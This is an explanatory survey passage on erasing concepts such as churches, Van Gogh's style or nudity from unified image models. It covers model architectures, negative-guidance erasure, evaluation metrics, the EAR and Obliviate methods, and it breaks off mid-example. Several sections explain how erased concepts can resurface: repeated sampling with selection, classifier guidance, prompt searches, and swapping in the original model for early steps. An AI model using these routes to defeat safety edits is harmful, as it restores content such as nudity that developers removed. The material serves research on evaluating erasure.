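# Erasing concepts from unified models that both understand and generate images

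## How unified models see and draw, and what it means to erase a concept

A unified multimodal model, or unified model, is a single AI model that takes in text and images and produces both. A user can give it a photograph and ask "What building is this?", or type "draw a church" and get a picture back. Concept erasure changes a trained model's weights (the numbers set during training) so that the model no longer generates one chosen concept but keeps its other abilities. A concept can be anything the model can depict and name, including a person, a brand, an artistic style, an object such as a church, or a kind of content such as nudity.

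Researchers first developed concept erasure for models that only generate images. A unified model also reads images and answers questions, so the effects of an edit are harder to predict. A model that has lost the ability to draw churches may or may not still recognise one in a photograph. If it can still describe what a church looks like, that description might be enough for it to draw one again. Much depends on which weights handle each task, and this varies between designs.

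### Chameleon: one set of codes for reading and drawing

Every open design described here is built around a transformer, a network that passes a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention lets a token take in information from other tokens. For text, a token is a word or a piece of one. A language model is a transformer that repeatedly predicts the next token and adds it to the sequence. For images, the model's designers must first decide what a token is.

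Meta's Chameleon (2024) takes the simplest approach. It uses one image tokenizer for both understanding and generating images, as *Janus* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out. The tokenizer cuts a picture into patches and replaces each patch with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, which turns the picture into a sequence of discrete codes called image tokens. When a user asks about a photograph of a church, the transformer receives the photograph as image tokens, followed by the question as text tokens, and predicts the words of the answer. When the user types "draw a church", the same transformer predicts image tokens one after another, and the tokenizer's decoder turns them into pixels.

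So a code that stands for a bit of stained glass in an input image stands for the same thing in an output image. *Twins* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that a shared token space naturally couples understanding and generation. This coupling complicates erasure. Each code covers only a small patch, so no single code means "church", and an engineer cannot erase the concept by deleting one codebook entry. The concept lies in how the transformer combines the codes, and the same transformer also interprets images.

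### Janus and Janus-Pro: two ways in, one backbone

Wu and colleagues argue that reading an image requires information about object categories and attributes, while drawing one requires local detail and texture. A single encoder that supplies both has to compromise, which they think mostly harms reading. Janus, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, therefore has two encoders and one shared backbone, the transformer layers that process both tasks. In *Janus-Pro*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept the architecture, changed the training and scaled the model up to 7 billion parameters.

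To answer a question about a photograph, the model uses an encoder named SigLIP, which turns the photograph, resized to 384 × 384 pixels, into a sequence of features that capture its meaning but little fine detail. A small two-layer network, the adaptor, maps these features into the backbone's input space, and the language model's ordinary output layer produces the words. For "draw a church", the prompt enters the same backbone, but a separate output layer picks image tokens from a codebook of 16,384 entries. The tokenizer shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 16, so a full drawing takes 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. Each token goes back into the backbone through a second adaptor before the model picks the next one.

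While drawing, Janus scores every candidate token twice, with the prompt and with an empty prompt, and combines the scores:

guided score = unconditional score + s × (conditional score − unconditional score)

This technique, called classifier-free guidance, exaggerates the prompt's contribution when s is at its default of 5. It works because the developers blanked out the text in 10% of the training examples, which taught the model to draw without a prompt. The erasure formula below reverses this arithmetic.

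Chen and colleagues report that training only the adaptors and the image output layer, with the weights of the language model backbone frozen, was enough to produce reasonable pictures from category names. The next training stage updates the backbone on a mixture of understanding and generation tasks, which may entangle the two abilities. The earlier result therefore doesn't show that drawing ability could be erased from the finished model without changing the backbone.

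### BAGEL: two experts that share attention

ByteDance's BAGEL separates the tasks further in. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, started from an existing language model and copied all of its trainable weights to make a second, full-size transformer. One copy, the understanding expert, handles text tokens and the tokens of images that the model is to read. The other, the generation expert, handles only the tokens of images in the making. Of 14 billion parameters, 7 billion are active for any one token. In every layer both experts' tokens meet in one self-attention operation. (Some later papers write as if only the feed-forward layers were separate. Deng and colleagues did test that variant, and dropped it.)

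BAGEL draws by flow matching, with no discrete codes. A separate autoencoder, which stays frozen during training, compresses a picture into a grid of continuous numbers, x₀. Training mixes that grid with random noise x₁ to give

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁, with t between 0 and 1,

and the network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, the straight line from picture to noise. To draw, the model starts from pure noise and follows the predicted line back, step by step, until a picture is left for the autoencoder to decode.

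When BAGEL answers the question about the building, the understanding expert processes both the photograph and the words, and the generation expert is not used. When the prompt is "draw a church", the understanding expert processes the prompt, while the generation expert processes the noisy picture and takes information from the prompt through attention. The generation expert is therefore used only for drawing, but the understanding expert is used for both reading and drawing. BAGEL is often described as having separate weights for the two tasks, which is only half right.

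In a controlled comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the full split reached lower training loss than a single dense transformer, most clearly on generation. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the two objectives may pull a model toward "distinct regions of the parameter space". The split model has about twice the dense model's parameters, so capacity could explain part of the gain, but the variant that duplicated only the feed-forward layers also did worse than the full split.

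### A language model that instructs a diffusion model

The loosest design connects two independent models. A language model that can already read images turns the prompt into a short series of internal vectors, called the conditioning signal. A small adapter passes this signal to a diffusion model, often a diffusion transformer, which starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. The language model answers questions about an image, such as "what building is this?", without using the diffusion model.

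Wu and colleagues do not call this design truly unified, because the language model cannot produce an image. Xie, Yang and Shou (2025), in *Show-o2*, use the term more broadly, dividing unified models into native ones, such as Chameleon, Janus and BAGEL, and assembled ones, such as MetaQueries. Deng and colleagues object to assembled models on practical grounds, because all the information from the language model must pass through a small number of vectors and some of it may be lost.

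The narrow connection is convenient for erasure, though. MetaQuery-XL keeps its language model frozen, so learning to draw did not change the parts it uses to read images. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, it scores exactly the same as the model it borrowed on two image-reading benchmarks (83.5 on MMBench and 58.6 on MMMU). An edit confined to the diffusion model would likewise leave image reading unchanged.

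### GPT-4o and its successors: what OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o in March 2025 and has published little about how it works. *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) places image generation "deep in the architecture" of the model. It describes the image generator as an autoregressive model, one that produces its output piece by piece, embedded natively within ChatGPT, unlike the company's earlier DALL·E, which is a diffusion model. *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (OpenAI, 2025) adds that the company trained on the joint distribution of online images and text.

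None of this settles how tokens become pixels. The announcement includes a sample image of a whiteboard, with a sketch of tokens passing through a transformer and then diffusion to become pixels. The sketch's text comes from a demonstration prompt, though readers could reasonably take it as a hint. OpenAI has disclosed even less about later systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), the company did not disclose the architecture of ChatGPT Images 2.0. The September 2026 system card for its successor, Images 2.5, covers training data and safeguards but not architecture, so outsiders cannot say which of its weights serve both image understanding and generation.

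### Which weights serve which task

*Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks unified models by how tightly reading and drawing share parameters, with Chameleon at the coupled end, BAGEL at the separated end and Janus-Pro between them. The table below shows this sharing for the two running examples, a plain question about a photograph and a plain text prompt. Image editing doesn't fit neatly into the table's columns, because BAGEL then passes the source picture through both of its encoders.

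| Design | Serves both tasks | Serves reading only | Serves drawing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Transformer, image codebook | Tokenizer's encoder | Tokenizer's decoder |
| Janus, Janus-Pro | Transformer | SigLIP encoder and its adaptor, text output layer | Image adaptor, image output layer, tokenizer's decoder |
| BAGEL | Understanding expert | Image encoder for reading | Generation expert, autoencoder's decoder |
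| Language model plus diffusion | Language model | Image encoder | Adapter, diffusion model |
| GPT-4o and successors | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The last column lists the parts of each model that an engineer can edit without affecting recognition. These make up half of BAGEL, but in Chameleon they consist only of a decoder that turns codes into pixels, and it is hard to see how anyone could adjust that to remove churches and keep town halls. As the first column shows, the prompt in every open design passes through weights that the model also uses for reading, so editing only later parts leaves whatever the model can say about churches in place.

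### What erasing a concept means

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that later papers still use as a baseline. The researchers worked on Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator that could produce nudity and imitate living artists. Its makers had shipped it with a filter, which anyone with the code could switch off. The makers then trained version 2.0 on a filtered dataset, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. On a set of 4,703 risky prompts, a detector still found exposed body parts in 417 of the new version's images, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Gandikota and colleagues edited the model's weights instead, because they wanted a method that took less compute than retraining and was harder to remove than a filter.

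Stable Diffusion consists of a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder, and the edit changes only the denoising network. At each step that network predicts the noise in a half-finished picture, either with the prompt (the conditional prediction) or without it (the unconditional one). The difference between the two is roughly the direction in which the word "church" pulls the picture. Ordinary generation exaggerates the pull, just as Janus does with its token scores. Erasure trains the network to do the reverse:

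target = unconditional prediction − η × (conditional prediction − unconditional prediction)

This is negative guidance, and η sets its strength. At η = 0 the target is the unconditional prediction, so the model would learn to ignore the word. At η = 1, the usual setting, the target is as far from the unconditional prediction as the original conditional prediction was, but in the opposite direction, so the word "church" now pushes the picture away from churches.

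The formula follows from a statement about probabilities. Let p be the original model's distribution over pictures and q the one that the editor wants:

q(x) ∝ p(x) / p(c | x)^η

Here p(c | x) is the probability that picture x shows concept c, so dividing by it makes pictures rarer the more they look like the concept. Bayes' rule replaces p(c | x) with p(x | c) p(c) / p(x). Taking the gradient of the logarithm then leaves the gradient of log p(x), minus η times the difference between the gradients of log p(x | c) and log p(x). Replacing those gradients with a diffusion model's noise predictions gives the target. The derivation therefore already includes a judgement about what a picture shows, although Stable Diffusion cannot express that judgement in words.

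Training requires only the concept's name, with no image dataset. The model being edited produces a partly denoised image from the prompt "church". A frozen copy of the original model makes both predictions on that image, and the target is computed from them. The loss is the squared distance between the edited model's conditional prediction and the target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the full formula. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 of these updates, each on one image.

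The choice of weights matters as much as the formula. The prompt's text enters the denoising network through the cross-attention layers. Editing only those layers removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and mostly preserves other painters' styles. Editing the remaining layers removes a concept's visual appearance whatever the prompt says, which suits nudity because it often appears when the prompt doesn't mention it.

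Erasure worked well on average but worst for churches. Gandikota and colleagues made ten edited models, each with one object class erased, generated 500 images per class and had an image classifier label them. Averaged over the ten models, the share of images in which the classifier found the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. For churches, it fell from 73.8% to 54.2%. The edit tended to remove the crosses but leave the building. Accuracy on the nine classes each model was supposed to keep also dropped, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Stronger erasure does more of this damage. With nudity as the target concept, raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of cases erased from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

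The method is still in use. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses the cross-attention version as a baseline, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an adaptation that replaces noise predictions with flow-matching velocities. But Gandikota and colleagues built the method for Stable Diffusion, which cannot interpret images, so they looked for side effects only in other generated pictures. Later methods for unified models also have to be checked for side effects on image understanding.

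### Three abilities and how to measure them

Checking whether a concept such as "church" has been erased from a unified model involves three abilities. Recognition is the ability to identify the concept in an input image. Generation is the ability to produce an image showing it. Verbal knowledge is the ability to describe it in text without being given an image, for instance by stating that churches tend to have steeples. An edit could in principle remove any of these abilities and leave the others.

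The basic measure of generation is the detection rate, the share of generated images in which a classifier finds the target concept. It has to be compared with the rate before erasure, because the original model may already have drawn the concept poorly. Stable Diffusion's rate for cassette players was 0.6% after erasure, but it was only 15.6% before. Classifier mistakes also affect the rate. The nudity detector raised extra false alarms for one body part, and Gandikota and colleagues had to check those images by hand. Finally, the rate covers only the prompts tested. A rate near zero for "an image of a church" does not show whether the model would still draw a church when given "a stone building with a steeple and a cross".

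Two other metrics track how well the model still draws everything else. FID measures the distance between a set of generated images and a set of reference images, where lower means closer. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (Vemishetty and Arora, 2025) describes CLIP score as the cosine similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the picture, so it estimates how well the two match. Both metrics are coarse, and neither can show that a concept has been erased. After the nudity erasure, FID improved from 14.50 to 13.68, but Gandikota and colleagues suspect this happened only because the reference photographs contain no nudity. Real photographs had a CLIP score of 0.1561, lower than every generator in the comparison.

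The standard tool for testing recognition is visual question answering (VQA), in which the tester shows the model an image, asks a question in text and scores the answer. Developers usually report broad benchmarks such as MMBench, on which Janus-Pro's 7-billion-parameter version scores 79.2 and BAGEL 85.0. A broad benchmark is a poor test of erasure because very few of its questions may concern the target concept, so a model could lose the ability to recognize churches and still score almost the same. A test of erasure needs photographs of churches, photographs of things that resemble churches, and questions that a model cannot pass by always saying yes. Even then, a wrong answer is ambiguous, because the edit may have damaged the model's use of the word "church" rather than its ability to recognize one. This is a reason to also let the model answer by describing the image or choosing between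 pictures.

VQA is also used to evaluate image generation, which is easy to confuse with testing a model's own understanding. Some measures of generation ask an outside model questions about the finished picture. In TIFA, one such measure described by Vemishetty and Arora, a language model writes questions from the prompt and a VQA system answers them from the picture. A high score is evidence about the picture, but it doesn't show whether the model that drew it can understand images.

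Verbal knowledge is the simplest to test, using text-only questions such as what a church looks like or which features distinguish it from a mosque. It needs a separate test because any language model trained on enough text can describe a steeple, even if it has no visual ability.

### Why anyone would remove only generation

For many concepts, the harm comes from generating an image rather than recognizing what is in it. Identifying who made a painting does not harm the artist, but generating imitations on request might. Likewise, a model can name a company's logo but should not put it on fake products, and a model that has to describe medical photographs should still not produce nudes.

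Moderation is a more pressing reason to preserve recognition, since a system has to detect what it may not draw. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a multimodal monitor that checks both the images users upload and the images the system produces. OpenAI uses a separate safety model for this. A developer who wanted one unified model to generate images and check its own output would need erasure to leave recognition fully intact.

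Understanding images also helps a model draw them. In *Understanding-in-Generation*, Lyu, Wong and colleagues (2025) had BAGEL draw a picture, check it against the prompt, write an instruction to fix whatever was wrong, and redraw, for up to four rounds. BAGEL's score on the TIIF benchmark rose from 66.54 to 71.11 for long prompts, but only by about a point and a half for short ones. Erasing recognition along with generation would weaken this loop for every prompt involving the concept. But if the model keeps recognition, the loop could bring the erased concept back. Asked for a church after churches had been erased, the model could draw a plain stone hall, notice that it has no steeple, and write an instruction to add one.

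## Whether a model could recognise what it cannot draw: the argument from probability

Let x be an image and c a concept such as "church". Generation draws an image from p(x | c), the distribution of images given the concept, and recognition estimates p(c | x), the probability that a given image shows the concept. A network need not keep the two consistent, so in principle a model can lose the ability to generate churches and still recognise them. But if it still occasionally draws a church for other prompts, a user can generate many images and use the model to pick out the churches.

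### Two conditionals that need not agree

The probability of an image and a concept occurring together can be written in two ways:

p(x) p(c | x) = p(c) p(x | c)

Here p(x) is how often an image turns up overall, and p(c) is how common the concept is. For any single distribution the two sides are equal. Xia, Qin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Dual Supervised Learning* that a network that has learned each direction from its own examples may break this equality. They added a training penalty equal to the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides, and tested it on image classification and generation, among other tasks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, the classifier's error rate fell from 6.43% to 5.40%, and the generator improved too.

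Xia and colleagues worked with two separate networks. A unified model shares weights between the two directions, but this doesn't impose the equality either. Perfect training in both directions would make them agree, but erasure deliberately worsens one of them. Since "draw a church" and "is this a church?" are different inputs, a large enough network can change its response to the first and keep its response to the second. Experiments are needed to show whether an edit to shared weights will achieve this.

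Even before editing, a unified model's answers in words can disagree with its pictures. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 646 questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture. On world knowledge, BAGEL got 88% right in words and 59% in pictures. OmniGen2, a language model joined to a diffusion model, got 86% and 36%. UniWorld-V1 scored about 93% both ways, so the gap is not inevitable. A picture can also be wrong because the model draws poorly, so these scores overstate how far the underlying knowledge differs.

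Unified models usually understand more reliably than they generate, as *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) notes, but there are exceptions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026) derived drawing prompts and questions from the same scene descriptions, and found that the model OmniGen could draw details that it failed to recognise.

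*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues more broadly that models' ability to generate can exceed their ability to understand. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at picking the right answer from a list. The paper's image tests are weaker evidence here, because Midjourney drew the pictures and other models, such as CLIP, had to recognise them. The claim about images is also relative to human ability, since the image models were less accurate at drawing than at recognising.

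### What Bayes' rule gives back

Dividing the equality by p(c) gives Bayes' rule:

p(x | c) = p(c | x) p(x) / p(c)

The right-hand side does not depend on the model responding to the word "church" as a drawing prompt. The formula also describes a procedure called rejection sampling, in which one draws images using other prompts, keeps each with probability p(c | x), and discards the rest. The kept images follow p(x | c), and the share kept is p(c). The edit may therefore have blocked only the prompt that names a church, while a model that still recognises churches can produce them by rejection sampling. To remove churches lastingly, an edit must stop the model from drawing them under any prompt.

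Selection can only return images that the edited model still generates, though. If the model still puts small chapels in the background of village scenes but never draws a cathedral, the procedure yields small chapels.

An invented example shows the scale of the problem. Suppose that an edited model never draws a church when asked for one, but that the prompt "a village street in the morning" produces a church in 2% of draws. The chance of at least one church in 100 draws is

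1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

A user still has to find the churches among the generated images. Suppose 2 in 100 images show a church, and the model's own recognition catches 95% of churches and wrongly flags 1% of other images. Out of 100 images, it will flag on average 1.9 churches (0.95 × 2) and 0.98 other images (0.01 × 98). About two-thirds of the flagged images are then churches, and with only about three flagged, a user can sort them by eye.

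The result depends heavily on the 2% rate. If only one draw in 1,000 is a church, 100 draws have about a 10% chance of containing one, and reaching a 90% chance takes about 2,300 draws. The same recogniser then produces a flagged set that is only 9% churches, because false alarms now outnumber real churches. A second check would help only if it made different mistakes, and the recogniser may well mistake a town hall with a pointed tower for a church both times.

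The example also shows why an average detection rate can mislead. A user with 100 tries will probably get a church even if the rate is only 2%, which looks like successful erasure. *Leak@k* (2025) makes the same criticism of how unlearning is evaluated in language models. It says that most evaluations check only the single most likely answer, and that an earlier attempt to use random samples averaged the leakage instead of tracking how it grows with repeated tries.

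Developers already have unified models choose among their own pictures to improve quality. In *UniGen*, Tian, Gao and colleagues (2025) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model draw 20 candidates per prompt, break the prompt into yes-or-no questions, answer them for each candidate and keep the four best. The model needed only 500 steps of extra training to do the checking. *IMUG-Bench* (2026) tests a similar procedure in conversations of several turns. Both use the same request for drawing and choosing. Recovering an erased concept, such as churches, would instead take a neutral prompt for drawing and a question about churches for choosing.

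However, the recogniser doesn't have to be part of the model. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested edited versions of Stable Diffusion, which cannot read images. In one test, they added extra noise at every drawing step, ran the model several times and kept the image that CLIP scored closest to the erased concept. For the cross-attention version of Gandikota and colleagues' method, the detection rate rose from 3.6% to 30.7%. In some cases, the test brought back a church where two methods of searching for a better input had failed. Both the noise and the selection contributed to the rise, and the figures do not separate their effects. Protection depends mainly on whether the model still produces the images, so removing recognition along with generation would do little to guard against selection, except for concepts that outside classifiers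 don't know, such as a private person's face.

### The cost of searching, and a shortcut

Rejection sampling can be impractically slow, and for some distributions there may be no faster method. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) supports this with a proof based on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Suppose each picture contains a random string s and the output f(s) of such a function. A generator can make these pictures quickly by picking s first, and a recogniser can easily check whether a picture shows a particular output. But drawing a picture with a chosen output requires finding a string that produces it, which is hard because f is hard to reverse. The real construction encodes f(s) more subtly, so that a modest neural network can represent the distribution. If one-way functions exist, every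 method of drawing pictures that meet a chosen condition is slow in some such cases. Under a stronger assumption, rejection sampling is close to the best method available.

So a good recogniser and a good generator don't guarantee affordable drawing on request. Churches are very unlikely to be a case of this kind, since image models learn to draw them from ordinary captions. For ordinary objects there is even a shortcut. It comes from the gradient of the logarithm of Bayes' rule, as negative guidance does:

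∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c | x)

An unprompted diffusion model supplies the first term at each step. The second term is the direction in which to change the half-finished picture so that a classifier assigns the concept a higher probability. This method, called classifier guidance, steers every sample toward the concept instead of sampling repeatedly until one happens to contain it.

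Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained a generator on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without giving it the labels. Its FID, a measure of overall image quality where lower is better, was 26.21. When a separate classifier guided the generator, FID fell to 12.00, close to the 10.94 of a generator trained with the labels. At least by this measure, the classifier's ability to recognise the images' classes made up for most of what the generator lost by training without labels.

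Two things limit what this implies for erasure. Dhariwal and Nichol's generator had seen every class in training, so the first term was intact. Their classifier had also learned from noisy images, so a unified model that reads only finished pictures would need extra training before it could guide generation in this way.

Dhariwal and Nichol's results also cast doubt on the argument's assumption that recognition stays reliable on the images in question. Without scaling up the gradient, the classifier gave the intended class a probability of around 50%, but the pictures visibly did not match that class, so they had to multiply the gradient by ten. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) observes that such steering resembles an adversarial attack, which changes an image until a classifier gets it wrong. Plain selection is milder, but it also favours images that the recogniser overrates.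 A unified model that recognises churches well in photographs may do worse on the odd images it generates after an edit.

Stopping a model from drawing churches is necessary for lasting removal but may not be sufficient. Dhariwal and Nichol mention earlier work in which a classifier hardened against adversarial attacks could produce images without a generator. Someone who holds a model's weights might conceivably exploit its ability to recognise churches in the same way.

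### What the edited model should draw

"Vanish" cannot quite mean a probability of zero. Under Gandikota and colleagues' formula with η = 1, an image that is 99% likely to be a church becomes 99 times rarer relative to one that is 1% likely to be a church. That is a large reduction, but some churches remain.

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, start from the distribution that should remain and extend the reduction from the concept's name to every prompt y:

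p*(x | y) = p(x | y) exp(−β E(x)) / Z(y)

E(x) measures how strongly an image shows the concept, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(y) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. This is the distribution closest to the original that keeps the average evidence of the concept, across all prompts, below a chosen limit. Images without the concept keep their relative probabilities, so the village street remains without the church. Of the two targets, this one fits the Bayes argument better. In practice, George and colleagues estimate E(x) with CLIP and set it to zero below a threshold, so a church that scores below the threshold is not penalised.

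Their ideal is a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. For a unified model, this conflicts with the aim of removing generation alone. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the ideal as a model whose outputs, in every modality, are distributed like those of a model retrained without the deleted image-text pairs. A model that had never seen a labelled church would probably be worse at recognising one, so by this standard intact recognition would count as incomplete unlearning. A better reference for erasing generation alone might be a model trained on examples of recognising churches but none of drawing them, though such a model might still be able to draw them.

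### Four possible results of an erasure

An edit that stops a model from drawing churches on request could have done any of four things. The table lists the result to expect from each one alone.

| What the edit did | Photograph of a church | Prompt "a church" | Many draws from neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed generation only | Recognised | No church | No churches |
| Removed generation and recognition | Not recognised | No church | No churches |
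| Cut only the link from the name | Recognised | No church | Churches as often as before |
| Taught a refusal and removed nothing | Recognised | A refusal or a substitute picture | Churches as often as before |

Standard erasure tests cover only the third column, where the rows barely differ. Measuring the last column requires many generated pictures and an outside classifier, because the edit may have damaged the model's own recognition. If none of 300 pictures contains a church, we can rule out only rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. The baseline is the original model's rate on the same prompts.

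A cut link and a refusal look alike in this table. If the link is gone, "church" should behave like a word the model never learned, and restoring the link should take examples that pair the word with pictures. A refusal should be easier to undo, since training the model to comply with requests for other refused concepts might get it to draw churches again without showing it any.

Lu and colleagues draw a related distinction between avoidance, where the edit redirects the prompt, and removal, where the concept itself becomes unlikely. The cross-attention edit looks like avoidance. When they searched for an artificial word that would make the edited model draw the concept, the detection rate reached 65.9%. The search uses example pictures, so it may put back some of what the edit took out. Gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to make the concept less likely, stayed at 0.6% under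 the same search. However, it did more damage to unrelated concepts, where accuracy was 52.2%, compared with 71.3% for the cross-attention edit.

Some edits don't fit neatly into one row. With STEREO, a method built to withstand such searches, the concept's detection rate was 0% for the plain prompt and 6.3% after the search. But when Lu and colleagues used the original model for the first 10 of 50 drawing steps and the edited model for the rest, the concept appeared in 21.2% of images.

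## Erasure experiments on unified models

Two research groups have published methods for erasing a chosen concept from models that generate images by predicting image tokens. *EAR* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edited Janus-Pro. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) edited Janus-Pro and two other models, and retested the earlier method. Some concepts almost disappeared from the images the edited models generated on request, while others were harder to remove. Neither paper reports showing an edited model a photograph of the erased concept and asking what it was. We therefore don't know whether the models could still recognize the concept, though the choice of which weights to edit and one general test of image understanding offer some clues.

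### Why negative guidance fails patch by patch

Negative guidance needs one prediction with the concept's name and one without. Janus-Pro can supply both because it already scores each image token with the prompt and with an empty prompt. Fan and colleagues tried the obvious adaptation, applying the formula to each of a set of randomly chosen image patches, but parts of the pictures became incoherent. The erasure also hardly spread to related words. After they had erased "nudity", prompts containing "naked" still produced nudity as before.

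They attribute the failure mainly to a difference in how the two kinds of model generate images. A diffusion model predicts the noise in the whole image at every step, so each training update covers the whole image. An autoregressive model predicts one patch at a time, and most of the 576 patches in a Janus-Pro image of a church may show sky, grass or road. Training on those patches changes how the model draws sky and grass without making it less likely to draw churches.

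The prompt also enters the two models differently. Janus-Pro has no counterpart to Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers, which an engineer can edit separately. Fan and colleagues add that a language model distinguishes related words more finely than Stable Diffusion's text encoder does, so suppressing one word has little effect on its synonyms. That fits the result for "naked", but they did not test the explanation separately.

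Erasure methods have also struggled on image generators that are not unified models, so the difficulty arises even when nobody is trying to preserve the ability to understand images. *Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) covers models that draw a whole picture at low resolution and then again at higher resolutions. In these models, adding or subtracting visual tokens, as negative guidance requires, often made generation collapse, and directly editing the attention weights erased almost nothing. In *Z-Erase*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report that earlier methods typically ruin generation in diffusion transformers that process text and image tokens with the same weights.

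### EAR: training the model to draw a substitute

Fan and colleagues give the model something else to draw. For each training prompt that names the concept, they use a second prompt with a surrogate in its place and the rest of the sentence unchanged. A pair might be "a church beside a river" and "a meadow beside a river". A frozen copy of Janus-Pro processes both prompts, and the copy under training processes only the first. The intended target for each image token is

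target = h_sur − η (h_tar − h_sur)

Here h_tar is the frozen model's internal prediction under the church prompt, and h_sur is its internal prediction under the meadow prompt. The formula is ordinary negative guidance with the surrogate prompt in place of the empty prompt. Fan and colleagues set η to 1.

Two further steps keep the training from damaging the rest of the picture. In windowed gradient accumulation, the method divides the token sequence into consecutive windows and adds up the error across a window W before it updates any weights:

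L_W = Σ ‖h_edited,t − h_sur,t‖², summed over the tokens t in W

Thresholded loss masking discards the update if L_W is below a threshold μ, which Fan and colleagues set at 0.05. A small L_W means that the edited model's predictions for that window already match those for the meadow, so the window probably shows river or sky.

However, the published window loss has no η term, and another passage of the paper describes a cross-entropy loss between patches. It is therefore unclear how strongly the method pushes away from churches and how much it only copies the substitute.

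The best window length was 100 tokens for nudity, 48 for churches and 24 for Van Gogh's style. Janus-Pro generates images on a 24 × 24 grid, so these windows cover about four rows, two rows and one row of the image. Fan and colleagues suggest that concepts covering more patches need longer windows, while styles need finer updates. But a painting style covers every patch, so the first half of that rule would predict a longer window for Van Gogh. Anyone erasing a new concept would have to search for the right length.

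They chose to update all modules in the first five layers of the backbone, because updating only the first four erased too little and updating eight or ten damaged unrelated concepts. (An earlier passage says that they mainly tuned the attention layers' query, key and value projections.) Training took only 50 steps, each with a new prompt.

The prompts for churches and Van Gogh came from Erase Concept Generator and Visual Filter (ECGVF), a benchmark that Fan and colleagues built. Six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each wrote three batches of ten prompt pairs. Janus-Pro then drew both prompts in each pair, and a classifier threw out the pair if the first picture lacked the concept or the second contained it. This filter probably explains why the original model's detection rate is 100% for both concepts.

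| Target concept | Detected before | Detected after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57.70% | 24.82% | 25.37 | 50.42 |
| Church | 100% | 11% | 25.37 | 29.63 |
| Van Gogh's style | 100% | 8% | 25.37 | 32.33 |

The church result looks much better than the 54.2% that remained in Stable Diffusion after the original method, although the prompts and models differ. Nudity was harder to erase, and the edited Janus-Pro still produced it for 382 of 1,539 prompts, down from 888 before editing. These prompts came from another dataset, Six-CD, and many use metaphor or only imply nudity, whereas the church prompts name the concept directly. The nudity training prompts had also not gone through the visual filter. FID doubled, which seems too large an increase to call moderate, as Fan and colleagues do.

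The nudity figures are also hard to interpret because, for many of these prompts, the original and edited models drew nearly the same picture, a dark silhouette below a blue sky. Fan and colleagues suspect that Janus-Pro fails to interpret prompts with odd formatting or rare words and outputs a memorised image instead. A nudity detector counts such a picture as clean. The original model's rate of 57.70% therefore understates how often it drew nudity when it interpreted the prompt correctly, and a low rate after an edit can partly reflect these failures rather than erasure.

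When asked for a church, the edited model tends to draw open terrain or a neutral background. It learned this from the surrogate prompts, and it would do the same if the edit had only redirected the word "church" and left the ability to draw churches intact. On the project page, Fan and colleagues call the erasure permanent, but they report no attempt to train the concept back in.

### Obliviate: two predictions for the same picture

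Shakibania and colleagues traced much of the instability to how earlier work compared predictions. If the frozen model draws one picture from the prompt "Coca-Cola logo" and another from an empty prompt, token 300 may fall on the edge of a can in the first and on a patch of wall in the second. The difference between the two predictions then reflects the difference between a can and a wall more than it reflects Coca-Cola, and training on it disturbs the model's image generation in general. When Shakibania and colleagues tried this on the model Liquid, the pictures broke down well before the logo disappeared.

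Their method, Obliviate, uses one picture for both predictions. The frozen model first draws a complete picture from the concept's prompt. It then goes over the resulting tokens twice, once with the prompt and once without, and at each position k scores every possible next token given the same preceding part of the picture, x_<k:

target scores = z(x_<k, no prompt) − η [z(x_<k, prompt) − z(x_<k, no prompt)]

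An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the unfinished picture contains a red can with the beginning of a white stroke, and only three patches could come next. With η = 2, the value used for Liquid, the formula gives:

| Next patch | Score with prompt | Score without prompt | Target score | Original probability | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More white lettering | 3 | 1 | −3 | 84% | 0.2% |
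| Plain red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11% | 12% |
| Bare metal | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4% | 88% |

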